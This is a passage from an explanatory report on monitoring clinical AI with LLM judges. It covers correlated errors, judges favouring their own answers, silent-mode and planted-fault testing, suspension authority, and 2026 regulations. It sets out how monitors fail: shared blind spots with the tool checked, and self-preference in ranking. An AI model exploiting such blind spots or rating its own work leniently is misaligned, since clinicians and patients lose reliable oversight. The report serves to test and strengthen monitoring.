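By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes in all four datasets Kohli tried, even though the panel's accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%. If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, 4.5% of faults will get past both. The second check still cuts misses by about half, but an independent one would cut them by 90%.

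*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in medicine. The team gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and a radiologist marked which wrong answers could lead to serious harm. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 models chose a dangerous answer. When the team combined models in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. Giving each model a short clinical explanation helped much more than voting, cutting dangerous errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians who wrote the explanations knew the right answers, so a hospital shouldn't expect as large a gain. Still, the result fits Ghafouri's finding that judges improved greatly when given health record data, while combining six judges added little.

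A monitor can also share errors with the tool it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Using a different kind of software as the monitor doesn't necessarily avoid this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model.

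A hospital should measure a monitor's sensitivity on errors that the hospital's own clinical AI tool has made, because a figure from another company's tool would not reflect any blind spots the monitor shares with the hospital's tool.

Amoei and colleagues propose a similar test for a model and the clinicians who work with it. The clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often each is wrong alone and how often both are wrong. In their example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors.

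That limit seems too strict. The model in the example is right in 84% of the cases that clinicians get wrong, so it could still be a very useful second check. The test also needs a lot of data. By the team's calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Counting shared errors is still worthwhile, especially for dangerous cases, and the team knows of no hospital that has published such a count.

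People and software can also stop being independent checks once they see each other's work. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model listed possible diagnoses either before or after a clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% of the time when it went first. A monitor should therefore produce its assessment before it receives the clinician's opinion.

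### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge may be biased if the text it assesses came from the same model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, the measure of bias is

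$$D=\bar r_{\text{others}}-r_{\text{own}}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank from the seven other judges and $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the model that wrote it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, D is 2. The quality of the answer can't explain the difference, because every judge ranks the same text.

All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 200 simulated consultations, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The review of 134 studies by Li and colleagues includes hiding the models' names among its remedies, but this did not help. The bias was slightly smaller when the names were visible, so the judges were probably responding to something in the writing, such as its style.

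This matters most when a hospital uses a judge to choose between two products and one of them is built on the judge's own model. A monitor that passes or fails one output at a time depends on scores instead of ranks, and judges favored their own answers less consistently in scores. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher, out of 5, than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, probably because it marked everything strictly, but still ranked them above 93.7% of its rivals' answers. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues can't yet say which judges were closest to expert opinion.

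*CLExEval* (2026) compared the scores that two older models gave their own clinical reasoning with the scores other models gave it. The medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, overrated itself by 0.096 and the general model, GPT-4o-mini, by 0.051. More seriously, even GPT-4o-mini, the judge that passed the fewest bad answers, passed nearly half of the answers that reviewers agreed were failures.

Choosing a judge from a different company than the one that made the tool is an easy precaution, but Kohli's results show that it doesn't replace testing the judge. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges, 36 reported no test for bias, and none checked whether a judge's performance stayed stable over time.

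### Testing the monitor

In a silent-mode trial, the monitor reads live outputs but staff don't see its flags. Reviewers judge the same outputs separately, which gives the hospital a false-alarm rate for its own patients before anyone spends time on the flags. Hiding the flags also keeps clinicians from correcting flagged notes before a reviewer reads them. But a silent trial can't show whether staff would act on a flag. It also needs an exception for the most dangerous errors, because an overdose should be corrected even if that affects the trial. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to secure the right to silent testing before signing a contract.

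Testers can measure the monitor's sensitivity by planting known faults in copies of sound outputs, as Ghafouri and Fox's team did, and should keep those copies out of real patients' records. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted faults, its sensitivity to faults of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. But people can plant only faults they have thought of. A wrong dose invented by a tester may also be easier to catch than one the clinical tool generated, because a monitor built on a similar model may rate the tool's dose as plausible. The test set should therefore also include real past faults.

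Rerunning fixed test cases every month, as suggested earlier, can reveal a change in the monitor itself. These cases go out of date when clinical guidelines change. Vendors can also tune a product to cases they have seen, so the hospital should keep some secret and replace them from time to time.

Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs can uncover faults that nobody anticipated, but it is slow when faults are rare. In the earlier example, a judge read 10,000 notes, flagged 382 and missed 15 faulty ones. A reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged notes has a 62% chance of finding none of the 15. Reviewers will find more faults if they also read notes from risky situations, such as visits where a doctor started a new drug. They should count these notes separately, because including them would make the overall fault rate look too high.

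These measurements apply to only one version of the monitor, so the hospital has to record the exact model, instructions and cutoff, and prevent unapproved changes. If a vendor retires the model, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same outputs before it switches.

### MedJUDGE's proposed triggers

Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework for LLM judges in healthcare. A hospital using it would issue an alert if the judge's performance on fixed cases moved more than 5% from its baseline, and would start a formal review if people overrode the judge more than 15% of the time.

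Neither trigger has been validated. Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe MedJUDGE as a conceptual framework whose requirements are hypotheses to test, and they don't explain how they arrived at 15%.

The first trigger could miss a serious failure. Suppose a fixed set of 200 cases includes 10 with dangerous errors. If the judge used to catch all 10 and now catches only 1, its overall accuracy has fallen by 4.5 percentage points, which is too little to set off an alert. Missed dangerous errors need their own alert threshold, and a single new miss may be enough to justify investigating.

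Whether overrides trigger a review depends on whether the hospital measures them as a share of flags or of all verdicts. In the earlier example, 297 of the judge's 382 flags were false alarms. Clinicians who correctly dismissed them all would override 78% of the flags, but only 3% of the judge's 10,000 verdicts. The 78% rate would trigger a review every month, while the 3% rate would stay far below the trigger. It would be better for each hospital to set its limits from its own silent-mode trial and investigate both large rises and large falls, since a fall may mean that staff have stopped checking.

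### Who should do the monitoring

Vendors, hospitals, independent bodies and regulators each have access to different evidence:

| Monitoring by | Access | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Cost to a small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its versions and many customers' outputs, but few patient outcomes | Knows the software better than local care | May lose sales if it reports faults | Low |
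| Hospital | Patient records, outcomes and staff, but rarely the model | Knows local care, but AI skills vary | May have built the tool or spent heavily on it | High |
| Independent body | Whatever hospitals and vendors share | Can specialize in monitoring | Depends on who pays | A fee and the work of preparing data |
| Regulator | Makers' files and incident reports, but few patient records | Broad, but spread over many devices | May have authorized the tool | Low |

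Review is the greatest burden for small hospitals because the number of notes that reviewers need to read depends on how rare faults are, and hardly at all on the size of the hospital. Reading 300 notes a month at 4.5 minutes each takes 22.5 hours. Those 300 notes are 0.6% of the total at a hospital that produces 50,000 a month, but 60% at one that produces 500. A vendor or an independent body can help by pooling notes from several hospitals. Twenty hospitals with 500 notes each have the 10,000 notes that made a doubling of faults easy to detect in the earlier example, although the average could hide a problem at one hospital.

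A hospital that built its own tool has a conflict of interest similar to a vendor's. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes an opinion piece in which Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

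It is probably best for vendors to test each new version and disclose the results, and for hospitals to audit a sample of outputs and patient outcomes. Independent bodies can then compare results across hospitals, which also gives small hospitals a way to check a vendor's claims.

### ECRI's work for the FDA

ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, may take on part of that role in the United States. On November 18, 2026, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that it had an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he was looking for hospitals to help build it but did not name any or give a timetable or contract value.

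ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract in a press release on December 3. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that the project will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyze 12 months of data and publish its findings on public dashboards. Yesil describes the project as a nationwide system that will monitor performance in real time, which goes well beyond what Schabacker announced.

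Schabacker also said that ECRI had extended its problem-reporting network to AI and had begun to receive reports. ECRI asks clinicians and hospitals to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or created a risk. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with the submitters. The network covers AI tools as well as medical devices, so it could collect scribe reports that never reach the FDA's database. But its reports will have the same limits as the FDA's.

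### Authority to suspend a tool

A monitor's findings protect patients only if someone can act on them. Schabacker said that health systems should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Amoei and colleagues also propose naming people who can pause a tool and requiring them to order a new audit after any safety signal or major version change.

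Any nurse or doctor should be able to stop an order placed by an agent that orders drugs. A senior clinician on duty could suspend the agent for a whole ward, including at night. Restarting the agent should require more evidence than stopping it, such as a rerun of the case that went wrong and no failures on a fixed set of test cases. The monitor could hold a suspicious order automatically, but people should decide whether to restart the agent, because the monitor may have missed the original fault.

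Suspending a tool can also do harm. If an AI scribe goes offline, doctors type their own notes, which is slow but familiar. If a hospital turns off software that moves suspected brain bleeds to the top of a radiologist's list, a patient with a bleed may wait longer. The hospital should therefore set separate suspension limits for each tool and rehearse how staff will work without it.

Nurses' accounts suggest that many hospitals have not settled who checks the monitor or who acts on its findings. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) draws on focus groups that researchers at the AI Now Institute held with nurses. It reports that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. The paper opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for mistakes and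 suggests corrections. She also spends a week looking for someone with the power to override the AI system that schedules her shifts, but finds no one.

The account uses a composite character, so it can't show how common these experiences are. It does show that every output "a human reviews" takes up somebody's working time, which is easy to overlook. Schabacker also questioned how much protection these reviews provide, since a clinician may only glance at an image. A hospital can tell reviewers exactly what to check, give them time to do it, and test how many planted errors they find, just as it would test software.

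### Rules in force in late 2026

US law puts most monitoring duties on device makers. They must report incidents to the FDA and, since February 2026, follow the quality standard ISO 13485, which requires them to collect and analyze feedback on devices in use. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Neither makers nor hospitals have a general duty to measure an AI device's accuracy after it goes into use, although the FDA can require it for a particular device.

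The FDA is still deciding what to require for generative AI. In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper asking for views on post-market monitoring, among other topics (FDA, 2026). The paper received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. The agency is also developing methods for testing AI devices before and after deployment, according to the University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

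The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires more of makers, who must actively collect data on a device's performance throughout its life and set thresholds for reassessing its risks. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk, which comes close to requiring them to look for safety signals. The AI Act will require hospitals to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it is dangerous, but this probably won't apply to most AI medical devices until August 2028.

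In Great Britain, regulations that took effect in June 2025 require device makers to have a surveillance plan and to report serious incidents and worrying trends. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. In October 2026, British and American regulators were still developing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

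None of these device rules prohibits automated monitoring or treats it as sufficient proof that a device is safe. A maker can use an LLM judge as one source of evidence, but ISO 13485, which European makers also commonly follow, requires makers to validate any software they use in their quality systems. Makers therefore have a legal duty to check some of their monitors. That duty doesn't extend to a hospital that runs its own judge, and scribes sold only for documentation generally fall outside device law. The FDA could give automated monitoring a more formal status by qualifying Stanford's supervisory agent as a Medical Device Development Tool, as ARPA-H hopes, but Stanford would first have to show how often the agent is wrong.
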